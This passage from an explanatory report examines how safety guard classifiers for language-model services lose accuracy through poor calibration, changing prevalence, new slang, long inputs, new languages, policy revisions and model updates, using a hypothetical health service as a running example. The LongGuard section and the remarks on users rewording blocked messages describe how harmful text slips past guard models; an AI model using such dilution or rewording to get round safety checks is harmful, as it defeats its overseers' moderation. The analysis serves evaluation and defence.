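Newer models are still poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 guard models on seven benchmarks in 2026 and found average ECEs from 8.75%, for its own model LLaDA-Guard, to 25.77%, for a small version of Granite. Qwen3Guard-8B, which was the best on average at ranking violating content above allowed content, had an ECE of 13.84%. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones, though they look somewhat better. On the three prompt datasets that both studies used, Llama Guard 3's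 ECE is about half as high in the newer study as in the older one. Choices such as the prompt template or the number of bins probably affect the results a good deal.

Calibration is worse on unfamiliar formats. Pham and colleagues report that every public guard model they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one format it had not been trained on, such as a log of an AI agent's actions. They trained their own model so that its confidence on each version of a case matched the probability it gave the correct label on the other versions. They penalised overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, since a reviewer can still catch a mistake made with low confidence. Together with the other parts of their training, this lowered average ECE on three unfamiliar benchmarks by 35 points.

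A classifier can have a low ECE and still give misleading scores, for two reasons. First, errors can cancel. Suppose that 100 messages score 0.9 and 80 of them violate the policy, while another 100 score 0.1 and none do. The classifier has a confidence of 0.9 in every answer and is right on 180 of the 200, so the ECE is zero, but both scores overstate the chance of a violation. Second, easy messages can outweigh the rest in the average. If a classifier correctly passes 98% of traffic with near certainty, a 40-point gap on the remaining 2% adds only 0.8 points to the ECE, and those may be the messages that a change of threshold affects. The health service would learn more by labelling a few hundred messages that score close to its threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and only 5% of those messages violate the policy, the service is blocking too much.

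*Temperature scaling* is the simplest fix for overconfidence. It divides the difference between the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" by a number $T$, which raises the odds $p/(1-p)$ to the power $1/T$. With $T=2$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09. The ranking of messages by score stays the same, and so do all decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but some decisions change at any other fixed threshold.

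Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on XSTest and applied it to other datasets. This lowered average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried *batch calibration*, which needs no labels because it adjusts scores using the model's average prediction over a batch. This can worsen calibration when most of a batch belongs to one class, as is likely in live traffic, where almost everything is harmless. On SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%.

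### Scores with nothing between 0 and 1

Adjusting a threshold is useful only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons before it answers, were at 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would change almost none of its decisions. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The paper's own guard model, which answers without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Its confidence also helped identify which cases to review. When it decided only the half of cases it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

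Chegini and colleagues traced how scores become so extreme by stopping models at successive points in their reasoning and asking for a verdict each time. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on, and the average over many false positives rose similarly. The model became as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, so no threshold could separate them.

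With false positives limited to 1%, the fine-tuned safety model had an average recall of 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. At those rates, the health service would catch 1,380 violations a day with reasoning and 4,000 without, with 9,900 false flags in either case. Individual benchmark results at this limit are noisy. On a test with 300 harmless items, 1% is three items, so a few confident mistakes can determine the threshold. But the pattern held for several families of models and for a second task, detecting false statements. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the advantages of each, though the deployer then has to run the model twice.

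### The same classifier at three levels of prevalence

Prevalence determines what a flag is worth, because precision is $\pi R / (\pi R + (1-\pi)F)$. If the health service's classifier keeps its recall $R$ of 90% and its false positive rate $F$ of 1% while prevalence $\pi$ changes, its million daily messages produce these flags:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
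| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 82.6% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15.3% |

The number of false flags barely moves, because nearly all traffic is allowed in every case. (Prevalence is probably part of the reason that Majumdar and colleagues found precision of 0.31 to 0.55 for four general-purpose models on random Bluesky posts and 0.87 to 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled.)

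Writing precision as odds makes the dependence easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 harmless items for every harmful one, so at least half of the flags are correct only if recall is at least 99 times the false positive rate. At 0.2%, recall has to be at least 499 times the false positive rate. In the many benchmarks with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, recall only has to exceed the false positive rate.

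### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

A model's scores also depend on prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that message $x$ violates the policy are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{violating})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{allowed})}$$

The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is how much more common the message is among violating messages than among allowed ones. Under prior shift it stays the same, because each class looks as it did before. When prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, only the first factor changes, so the corrected score $p'$ satisfies

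$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that half of a model's training data was harmful, and that the model gives a message a score of 0.9. The score's odds are 9 and the training data's prior odds are 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the new prior odds are 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9/99, which is a probability of about 0.083. The score was right for traffic in which half of messages are harmful, but on the health service's traffic the policy allows eleven out of twelve messages with that score.

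The same correction turns 0.99 into 0.5, and 0.5 into 0.01. A deployer that leaves this model's threshold at 0.5 will therefore flag messages with a 1% chance of violating the policy. That is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag. A deployer may believe that of instructions for poisoning someone, but probably not of messages about buying sleeping pills without a prescription.

LLaDA-Guard makes the assumption easy to see, because its score $s$ is an estimate of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. *Safety Reconstructed* flags content when $s > 0$, states that this assumes violating and allowed content are equally common, and concedes that the real ratio is often unknown. A deployer that knows its costs and prevalence can use this rule instead:

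$$s \;\ge\; \ln\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}} + \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At a prevalence of 1%, the threshold is 4.6 if the two errors are equally bad and 3.2 if a miss is four times as bad.

Correcting scores for prevalence doesn't fix faults in the original scores. If a model is overconfident, its corrected scores will be too, and a score of exactly 1 stays at 1 whatever the prevalence. The correction also requires the prevalence in the training data, which vendors often don't publish, and scores that haven't already been calibrated on live traffic. The most serious difficulty is that the harmless examples in the training set may be very different from the deployer's harmless traffic. If they were recipes and homework questions, the model hasn't learned how common frank questions about overdoses are among allowed messages, so its likelihood ratio for those questions is wrong before the correction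 is applied.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A deployer can sometimes estimate the new prevalence without labelling any new messages. If it knows recall and the false positive rate from an earlier labelled sample, the share of traffic that the classifier flags, $q$, is $\pi R + (1-\pi)F$. Solving for prevalence gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

Suppose the health service's flag rate rises from 1.89% to 2.78%. The estimated share of violating traffic is then $(0.0278 - 0.01)/(0.90 - 0.01)$, or 2%, up from 1%. It has doubled, although the flag rate has risen by less than half.

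The formula is unreliable when violations are rare. An error in $F$ shifts the estimate by slightly more than the same amount, which matters little at a prevalence of 20% but a great deal at 0.2%. If a service assumed a false positive rate of 1% when the true rate was 1.2%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.42% when the true prevalence was 0.2%. To measure a false positive rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the service would need to label roughly 9,500 allowed messages. Low recall makes the estimate less reliable still, because $R - F$ is then small. With a recall of 13.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula multiplies any error in the flag rate by almost eight.

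It also assumes prior shift and gives wrong estimates under other kinds of shift. Suppose users start pasting 20,000 hospital discharge letters a day, all of which the policy allows, and the classifier flags a tenth of them. The estimate rises from 1% to 1.18%, while true prevalence falls slightly, to 0.98%. If the service instead starts prohibiting questions about foreign pharmacies, and users send 5,000 of these a day that the classifier doesn't flag, true prevalence rises to 1.5% while the estimate stays at 1%.

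The deployer can catch some of these failures by repeating the calculation at several thresholds, with the recall and false positive rate measured at each. Under prior shift, the estimates should agree, apart from sampling error. If a threshold of 0.3 implies a prevalence of 1% and a threshold of 0.8 implies 3%, at least one class of messages has changed. But the estimates can also agree when they are wrong. In the pharmacy example, the classifier's scores haven't changed, so every threshold would give the same wrong estimate.

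### Strict and loose settings

Developers who sell one model to many deployers can't decide for all of them how to weigh missed harmful content against false alarms, so some offer settings of different strictness. Qwen3Guard lets each deployer choose whether its "Controversial" label counts as unsafe. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that neither setting was better on every dataset. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 on ToxicChat's prompts was 63.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode, but on Aegis 2.0's prompts it was 86.2% in strict mode and 82.4% in loose mode. The people who labelled the two datasets evidently used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

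A graded score allows finer adjustment. FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues' own model, scores each item from 0 to 100 for severity. A deployer can flag items that score at least 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate or 60 for loose, or choose a cut-off using a small labelled sample. To test the model, they had annotators sort 4,000 items into five levels of severity. Half the items were benign, and the rest were spread evenly over the other four levels. Strict enforcement prohibits all four levels above benign, moderate the top three and loose the top two. The table shows F1 on prompts, with an added row for a classifier that flags everything.

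| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |
| WildGuard | 78.8% | 74.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| FlexGuard, fixed cut-offs | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-offs | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |

Qwen3Guard's F1 falls from strict to loose enforcement partly because violations make up half of the items under strict enforcement and only a quarter under loose, and F1, like precision, drops as violations become rarer. Ding and colleagues treat the fall as a sign that Qwen3Guard can't adapt, but comparing classifiers at the same strictness is fairer. FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard differ little under strict enforcement, and FlexGuard does clearly better under loose. This comparison may favour FlexGuard, though, because a language model graded its training data and a language model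 also proposed the benchmark's labels before people corrected them.

The study also gives a reason not to choose a threshold by maximising F1. The researchers did this for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, and on responses under strict enforcement both models scored an F1 of 66.67%, exactly what a classifier would score by flagging every response. The chosen thresholds had probably made both models flag nearly every response, which no deployer would accept. Choosing thresholds by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false flags would have ruled this out unless misses were far worse.

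Severity is also different from probability. A message can be certain to violate a minor rule, or have a 5% chance of being a plan to poison someone. The cost rule accounts for both if $c_{FN}$ rises with severity. If missing the poisoning plan is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about 0.02, so the service should flag the message with a 5% chance. If missing the minor violation is only a tenth as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about 0.91. A deployer can't separate severity from probability once they are combined in a single score from 0 to 100.

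A single score also cannot serve deployers who disagree about which kinds of content to prohibit, because a strict threshold flags everything that a loose one flags. The health service permits frank questions about lethal doses and prohibits requests for illegal sedatives. A forum on drug policy might permit people to discuss where they buy sedatives but prohibit any mention of lethal doses. Whichever kind of message scores higher, one of the two deployers will need the opposite order, and changing the threshold cannot reverse the order. Separate scores for each category would solve this case if the vendor's categories distinguish between the two kinds of message.

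## How accuracy falls as users, language and policy change

A classifier's false positive rate can rise even if nobody touches the model or its threshold, because the rate is an average over everything that harmless users send. Suppose that frank questions about drug safety make up 2% of the health service's harmless messages. The classifier wrongly flags 40% of them but only 0.2% of other harmless messages, so its false positive rate is

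$$0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.002 \approx 1.0\%$$

Then a popular television drama shows an accidental overdose, and drug-safety questions grow to 10% of harmless messages:

$$0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.002 \approx 4.2\%$$

False flags rise from about 9,900 to about 41,400 a day, while the classifier catches the same 9,000 violations, so precision falls from 47.6% to about 18%. This is covariate shift, because only the mix of messages has changed.

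The classifier had this weakness before the drama, but it was hard to see. A test set with 1,000 harmless messages would have contained about 20 drug-safety questions, and the classifier would have wrongly flagged about eight of them. That is 0.8% of the set, which would have looked tolerable. A deployer that had measured the false positive rate for each topic could have calculated the 4.2% in advance. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) say that deployed safety classifiers often fail for two reasons, changing traffic and the policy learned in training, and both apply here.

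### A self-harm detector outside its training forum

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a detector built at IBM that did well in testing but badly in use. They trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, labelling everything from SuicideWatch as self-harm and everything from a forum for teenagers as harmless. They ran it on 20,000 prompts and responses from internal logs of people's exchanges with language models. Five annotators had labelled the logs, and the researchers kept only items on which all five agreed.

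They suggested that the results were poor because text written by language models differs from text written by people, and because people use language models for far more subjects than the two forums cover. The table shows the original detector and two that they retrained.

| Detector | Test data | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-out Reddit posts | 98.1% | 96.0% | 1.77% |
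| Original | The same posts, paraphrased by a model | 97.3% | 69.9% | 1.87% |
| Original | Logs | 30.2% | 36.0% | 0.37% |
| Retrained, three classes | Logs | 82.2% | 93.3% | 0.09% |
| Retrained, two classes | Logs | 75.2% | 95.5% | 0.14% |

The original detector's false positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, although Zhang and Ren say that a high level of false refusals made such detectors almost unusable. The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 logged items concerned self-harm. At that prevalence, even a detector that had kept its Reddit recall and false positive rate would have had a precision of about 20%, so the rarity of self-harm is enough to explain the low precision. Recall did get worse, as the detector found only 32 of the 89 items.

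Two of the paper's five experiments tested the first explanation. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%. To check that the paraphrases kept their meaning, they compared numerical representations of each post and its paraphrase, and more than 98% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

That check is too weak to support the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, the paraphrase of a teenager's post about hiding their age online added the words "or just disappearing". The detector reasonably flagged the new version, but the researchers counted this as an error because the similarity was 0.86. Some of the lost recall may also come from paraphrases that dropped the worrying part of a post. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested other guard models and found that rewording alone had little effect. On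 every model, English paraphrases changed verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo edit did.

To test the second explanation, Zhang and Ren ran the original detector over the logs, had people check what it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data as a third class called "neutral". They also trained a two-class detector without the teenagers' posts, using only the false alarms as harmless examples. Both new detectors did much better than the original on the logs and about as well on Reddit. In a separate set of 6,000 questions put to an AI platform, only eight were about self-harm. The original detector appears to have found one of them, while the three-class detector found all eight and the two-class detector found six.

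The added examples were all harmless, yet recall rose from 36% to more than 93%. This suggests that the original detector had learned to distinguish one Reddit forum from another, and that training on a wider range of harmless text made it rely more on signs of self-harm. The added text differed from Reddit in both authorship and subject, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The gains may also be smaller in practice. The training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, the researchers do not report whether they kept the two separate, and requiring five annotators to agree removed the borderline cases.

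The last experiment compared the retrained detectors on two public moderation benchmarks. Accuracy was high, but precision, recall and F1 were low. Zhang and Ren blame the benchmarks, which contain few self-harm cases and some doubtful labels, such as a question about encouraging a partner to gain weight that is labeled as self-harm. Their complaint is fair, but the example also shows that a detector tuned to one deployer's logs may not match what another deployer counts as self-harm.

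### New words, new topics and changed meanings

Traffic also changes when the same people keep using the same product, because their topics and vocabulary change. A new nickname for a sedative is a word the classifier has never seen. The classifier can also handle messages on a new topic badly even when all the words are familiar, such as "second dose" when a vaccine comes out. If a familiar word gains a second meaning, what the classifier learned about it becomes misleading.

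*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) measured how new words and topics affect classifiers, using 256,173 reader comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected about 6.6% of the comments. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from before November 2019 and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on other comments from the last eight months.

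| Month | F1, trained on older comments only | F1, trained on the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The older classifier's sharpest drop came with the pandemic. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the January and February comments and 3,019 times in the March and April comments. A random split between training and test data would have hidden much of this decline, because the training data would have included pandemic comments.

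Outdated vocabulary can't explain the whole fall. The older classifier lost 0.18 by June, but the one trained on the whole period also lost 0.12. Two-thirds of that classifier's training data came from before the test period, so it was partly out of date too, but some months' comments may also have been harder to classify. F1 also depends on each month's mix of abusive and acceptable comments. The older classifier's recall, averaged over the two classes, fell by much less, from 0.661 to 0.605.

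Justen and colleagues also divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the test comments were newer than the training comments, but fell little or not at all when they were older. The researchers suggest that news coverage adds new words while keeping old ones, so a recent classifier's training data still includes the words that were common a year earlier.

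Words that gain a new meaning cause a different problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of "gammon", a kind of ham whose name became a political insult in Britain. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, searched more than 20,000 candidate terms for everyday words that had gained a hateful meaning and kept a harmless one. They found 19, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". A classifier that passes "gammon" will miss insults, but adding the word to a blocklist will also block recipes.

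When a word such as "gammon" becomes an insult but keeps its older meaning, the rest of the message usually shows which meaning the writer intended. The insults are new messages that the classifier has to learn to recognise, which is covariate shift. In a short reply such as "typical gammon", text that was once correctly labelled "harmless" may now need the opposite label, which is concept shift. More examples of the insult in context would help the classifier with longer messages, but the short reply would still be ambiguous.

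### Where accuracy falls little or irregularly

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The table shows F1 on the hateful posts for five of them. People wrote some of the RoBERTa models' training examples to fool earlier versions, a method called *adversarial training*. Each version had one more round of this training than the version before it.

| Model | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
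|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Perspective API | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, round 4 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Most models got worse on hateful posts over the six years and better on the rest. The researchers suggest that models rely on old associations between words and hate and miss newer ones. But the share of hateful posts also changed, which affects F1. FLAN-T5-small, which caught no hateful posts in any year, had an F1 of 0.67 on non-hateful posts in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022. A model that labels every post non-hateful gets those scores when about 50% and 71% of posts are non-hateful, so the hateful share seems to have fallen from half to roughly 30%.

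That accounts for most of GPT-4o's decline. Judging from its F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. Perspective API caught about a third of hateful posts in both years. The study is therefore weak evidence that these models failed to keep up with changes in language, though FLAN-T5-xl's recall seems to have dropped by several points. The year-to-year swings are also hard to interpret because the scores suggest that 2017 had only about 120 posts.

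Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did not make models more robust to changes over time, because the three RoBERTa models with more rounds of it had lower average scores than the first. Those averages show that the extra training didn't improve accuracy on these posts, but they don't measure how much accuracy changed from year to year. The extra training produced no consistent gain in stability either. The versions from rounds 2 and 3 varied less from year to year than the first version but were less accurate, while the round 4 version lost most of its early lead after 2017.

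Standard hate speech benchmarks seemed to have little value for predicting which models would do well on these dated posts. The correlation between a model's rank on the posts and its rank on each of four benchmarks was between −0.15 and −0.28, and all four 90% confidence intervals included zero.

In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) tested ordinary text classifiers, not safety classifiers, on three datasets that spanned 6 to 19 years. They gave every year the same balance of labels to avoid the problem of changing prevalence. Even the best language model lost more than 10% of its performance at identifying a social media post's position on an issue when the posts were five years newer than its training data. Judging whether posts were positive or negative became only slightly harder over time. Performance on future book reviews did not fall, probably because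 reviewers' vocabulary shrank over the years.

Different kinds of classifier lost accuracy in much the same way on each dataset, so the subject seems to affect the decline more than the design of the model does. For the health service, this suggests that a rule about lethal doses of common painkillers may need little attention for years, while a rule about buying drugs illegally could go out of date quickly because the slang changes.

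### Longer conversations

Users may also start to send much longer messages, or continue a conversation for hours. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guard models on long inputs by placing a short harmful or harmless passage inside neutral Wikipedia text. They varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guard set-ups, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs.

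| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

(WildGuard's last figure is partly a formatting problem. About 40% of its outputs at that length were unreadable, and the researchers counted those as wrong.)

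The models flagged harmless inputs only slightly more often, by 1.3 points on average. Suppose a patient pastes a long hospital discharge letter into the health service and asks at the end where to buy sedatives without a prescription. A classifier with this weakness would probably pass the whole message. If more users did the same, the deployer would see fewer flags and might conclude that users were behaving better.

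Chen and colleagues tested whether recall fell because the input was longer or because the harmful passage was diluted, making up a smaller share of the input. Recall fell by 51 points when they filled the input with neutral text, but by 18 points when they filled it with copies of the harmful passage, so most of the loss came from dilution. In six of the models, they also measured *attention*, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input. The weight on the harmful passage was three to five times lower in the longest inputs than in the shortest.

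Users rarely put a single harmful sentence in the middle of 30,000 words of encyclopedia text. The researchers repeated the test with real chatbot conversations as filler, and the average recall of the six models fell from 68.7% to 27.3%. This is closer to live traffic, but the harmful passage was still unrelated to the conversation around it. In a real conversation the topic may build up over many turns, which could make the harm easier to recognise or spread it across so many turns that no single one contains it.

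Guard models' results on conversations written by people vary widely. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.695 for a small version of Llama Guard 3 on one such set, but 0.997 for Qwen3Guard. A deployer therefore can't assume that a guard model will fail on long conversations, or that one with a good score on short conversations will also do well on long ones.

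### New languages

When a service opens in a new country, its classifier may have to judge text in a language that was rare in its training data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports results from the developers of a small multilingual guard model, who tested it on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The model missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. The conversations were the same, so the difference comes from the language or the quality of the translation. The true gap could be wider, because the developers generated some of the model's training data from its failures on this benchmark.

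A large gap between languages can have little effect on overall recall. If a tenth of the health service's violations were in Hindi and the rest in English, those miss rates would lower overall recall only from 95.4% to 93.6%, even though the classifier would miss almost five times as large a share of violations in Hindi as in English.

Policy-conditioned classifiers may also have to apply a policy written in one language to a conversation in another. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies and conversations based on questions from experts in six African countries, then translated both into ten African languages. The table shows F1 for five guard models, including the multilingual model PolyGuard (not the Poly-Guard benchmark).

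| Model | Everything in English | English policy, translated conversation | Everything translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| PolyGuard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |

Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better when the policy stayed in English, so deployers using them should probably not translate it. DynaGuard did better when the policy and the conversation were in the same language. PolyGuard's score did not fall, but it was already low. The researchers wrote one compliant and one violating conversation for each question, so a classifier that flagged every conversation would score around 67%.

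The researchers used Google Translate, removed translations with low quality scores, and had native speakers check samples in four languages. Some mistakes probably remain, and they would lower the scores even of a model that read each language perfectly. Users writing in their own language would also use slang and mix languages in ways that translations do not, so real traffic could be harder than this test.

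Training can close most of the accuracy gap between languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a guard model trained on English and ten Indian languages. The model's F1 on users' prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the other ten languages. The gap seems to come mainly from what the training data covers.

Expanding to a new country can also change the intended policy. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions because general categories of harm leave out local requirements. If the health service opens in a country where a common painkiller is a controlled drug, a faithful translation of an allowed English question could violate the policy there. The service would then need new labels as well as a classifier that understands the language.

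### When the policy changes

A policy revision is concept shift with a known date. Justen and colleagues give two examples from comment moderation: a new hate speech law, and a manager's decision to reject fewer comments. (Their own labels record what moderators decided at the time. If moderators became stricter or more lenient during the pandemic, some of the decline they measured would be concept shift, and their data can't separate it from the effect of new vocabulary.)

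The effect on the error rate depends on how well the classifier followed the old rule. Let $C$ be the set of messages whose correct label changes. There are only two labels, so each correct decision on $C$ becomes an error and each error becomes correct. If $g$ is the old policy and $g'$ the new one, the error rate changes by

$$Q(f \neq g') - Q(f \neq g) = Q(C \text{ and } f = g) - Q(C \text{ and } f \neq g)$$

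The better a classifier had learned the old rule, the more errors a revision causes. Suppose the health service prohibits questions about getting naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdoses, without a prescription. The service receives 2,000 such questions a day, and the classifier flags 90% of them. Then the law changes, and the service decides to allow these questions. The classifier's 1,800 correct flags become false flags and its 200 misses become correct decisions, so it makes 1,600 more errors a day. Its overall error rate rises from 1.09% to 1.25%.

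Precision falls from 47.6% to 38.1% while recall stays at 90%. Earlier, when the service prohibited questions about foreign pharmacies, recall fell but precision did not. This time, people who review only flagged messages will notice the problem if they know about the change.

Stored labels also become wrong on the day the policy changes. In a test set of 20,000 messages, about 40 will be questions about naloxone still labelled "violating". The deployed classifier will score as well on this test set as it did the week before. A new classifier that followed the revised policy perfectly would be marked wrong on all 40, so the test would be biased towards the classifier that still enforces the repealed rule.

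A deployer can prepare for a policy revision in a way it can't for changes in slang or news, because it decides when the revision takes effect. Before announcing the new rule, it can search its stored messages for those the rule covers, have people relabel them, and count how many the classifier would get wrong. The search is the least reliable step, because a search for "naloxone" would miss brand names, misspellings and people who ask for "the spray that stops an overdose".

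### When users react to the classifier

People whose messages are blocked may try different words or go elsewhere, so a classifier changes its own traffic. Researchers call it *performative prediction* when a model's decisions alter the data it will see next. Traffic $Q$ now depends on the learned policy $f$, so the error rate becomes $Q_f(f \neq g)$. A deployer can't predict a new classifier's error rate just by running it on old messages, because users will respond to it differently.

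The effect can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. Consider the 99,000 drug-safety questions that the health service received each day after the television drama, of which the classifier wrongly flags 40%. If users do nothing when it blocks them, precision is about 18%. Suppose instead that each of them keeps rewording the question until it gets through, and that every attempt has the same 40% chance of a flag. The 99,000 users then produce

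$$99{,}000 \times \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.4} = 66{,}000$$

false flags a day instead of 39,600, and precision falls to about 12%.

Now suppose that the classifier flags bluntly worded questions and passes the rest. Half of the people who would have asked bluntly leave the service, and the other half learn to phrase their questions more gently, so drug-safety questions no longer trigger flags. The classifier now raises about 1,800 false flags a day, and its precision is 83%. Neither the classifier nor the policy has changed, but 19,800 questions a day that the deployer wanted to answer no longer arrive. The classifier's error rate looks excellent because it counts only the messages that people still send.

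These figures are hypothetical, and the real ones would be hard to measure. A deployer can see in its logs that a user sent three similar messages in a minute, but a user who stops coming back may have left for many reasons. People who intend harm also adapt. They routinely turn everyday words into coded insults to get past filters, according to Franzese and colleagues.

These reactions also affect later classifiers. Once blunt questions about overdoses have disappeared from the health service's traffic, a new sample of messages will contain hardly any, however carefully people label it. A classifier trained on that sample would have little chance to learn that the policy allows such questions, and would probably block the next one from a frightened relative.

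## Changes in the model and software around the classifier

A classifier's input can also change while users go on sending exactly the same messages. In most products, a message $x$ passes through other software before the classifier scores it. A template adds text around it, a length limit may cut it short, and some classifiers work from numbers that another model has computed. If $\phi(x)$ is what finally reaches the classifier, its decision is $f(\phi(x))$ and the disagreement region is

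$$D = \{x : f(\phi(x)) \neq g(x)\}$$

An engineer who changes $\phi$ moves this region without touching the classifier, its threshold or the policy.

### Classifiers trained on another model's representations

A chatbot's language model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called embeddings or hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier that developers train on those numbers. It adds little computation, because the model produces the numbers anyway. A new version of the model produces different numbers for the same message, so a probe trained on the old version may no longer classify messages accurately.

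Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They computed embeddings for 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic, and trained a logistic regression to identify the toxic half. They then kept the classifier fixed and perturbed the test embeddings. Perturbations of size 0.02 reduced its AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8.

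Confidence can stay high because it measures only how far an embedding lies from the classifier's boundary. For an embedding $z$, the classifier computes a score and a confidence:

$$s = w \cdot z + b, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|s|}}$$

The boundary is the flat surface where $s = 0$. The classifier labels a comment "toxic" with 85% confidence if it scores 1.7, and "not toxic" with 85% confidence if it scores −1.7. Suppose half of the comments score 1.7 and half −1.7, and a perturbation shuffles them between the two sides at random. Every comment is still the same distance from the boundary, so average confidence is still 85%, but the labels are now unrelated to whether the comments are toxic.

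The perturbations were larger than the paper suggests. It describes a perturbation of size 0.02 as rotating an embedding by about 1°. In its main formula, however, 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each of 896 coordinates, so the total noise has a length of about $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$. Because the embeddings have a length of 1, this rotates them by roughly 31°. The 1° figure fits a variant that pushes every embedding in the same direction. That push adds almost the same amount to every score, so it should hardly change their ranking, yet the paper reports an AUC near 50% for this variant too, at its largest setting.

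The paper's own calculation doesn't explain the collapse either. It assumes a typical score of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that much noise would reverse only about one decision in twenty. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that their perturbations may not resemble real updates, and they tested only a simple classifier on two small models. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much damage an ordinary update does, though it illustrates well how confidence can mislead.

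### Tests on real model updates

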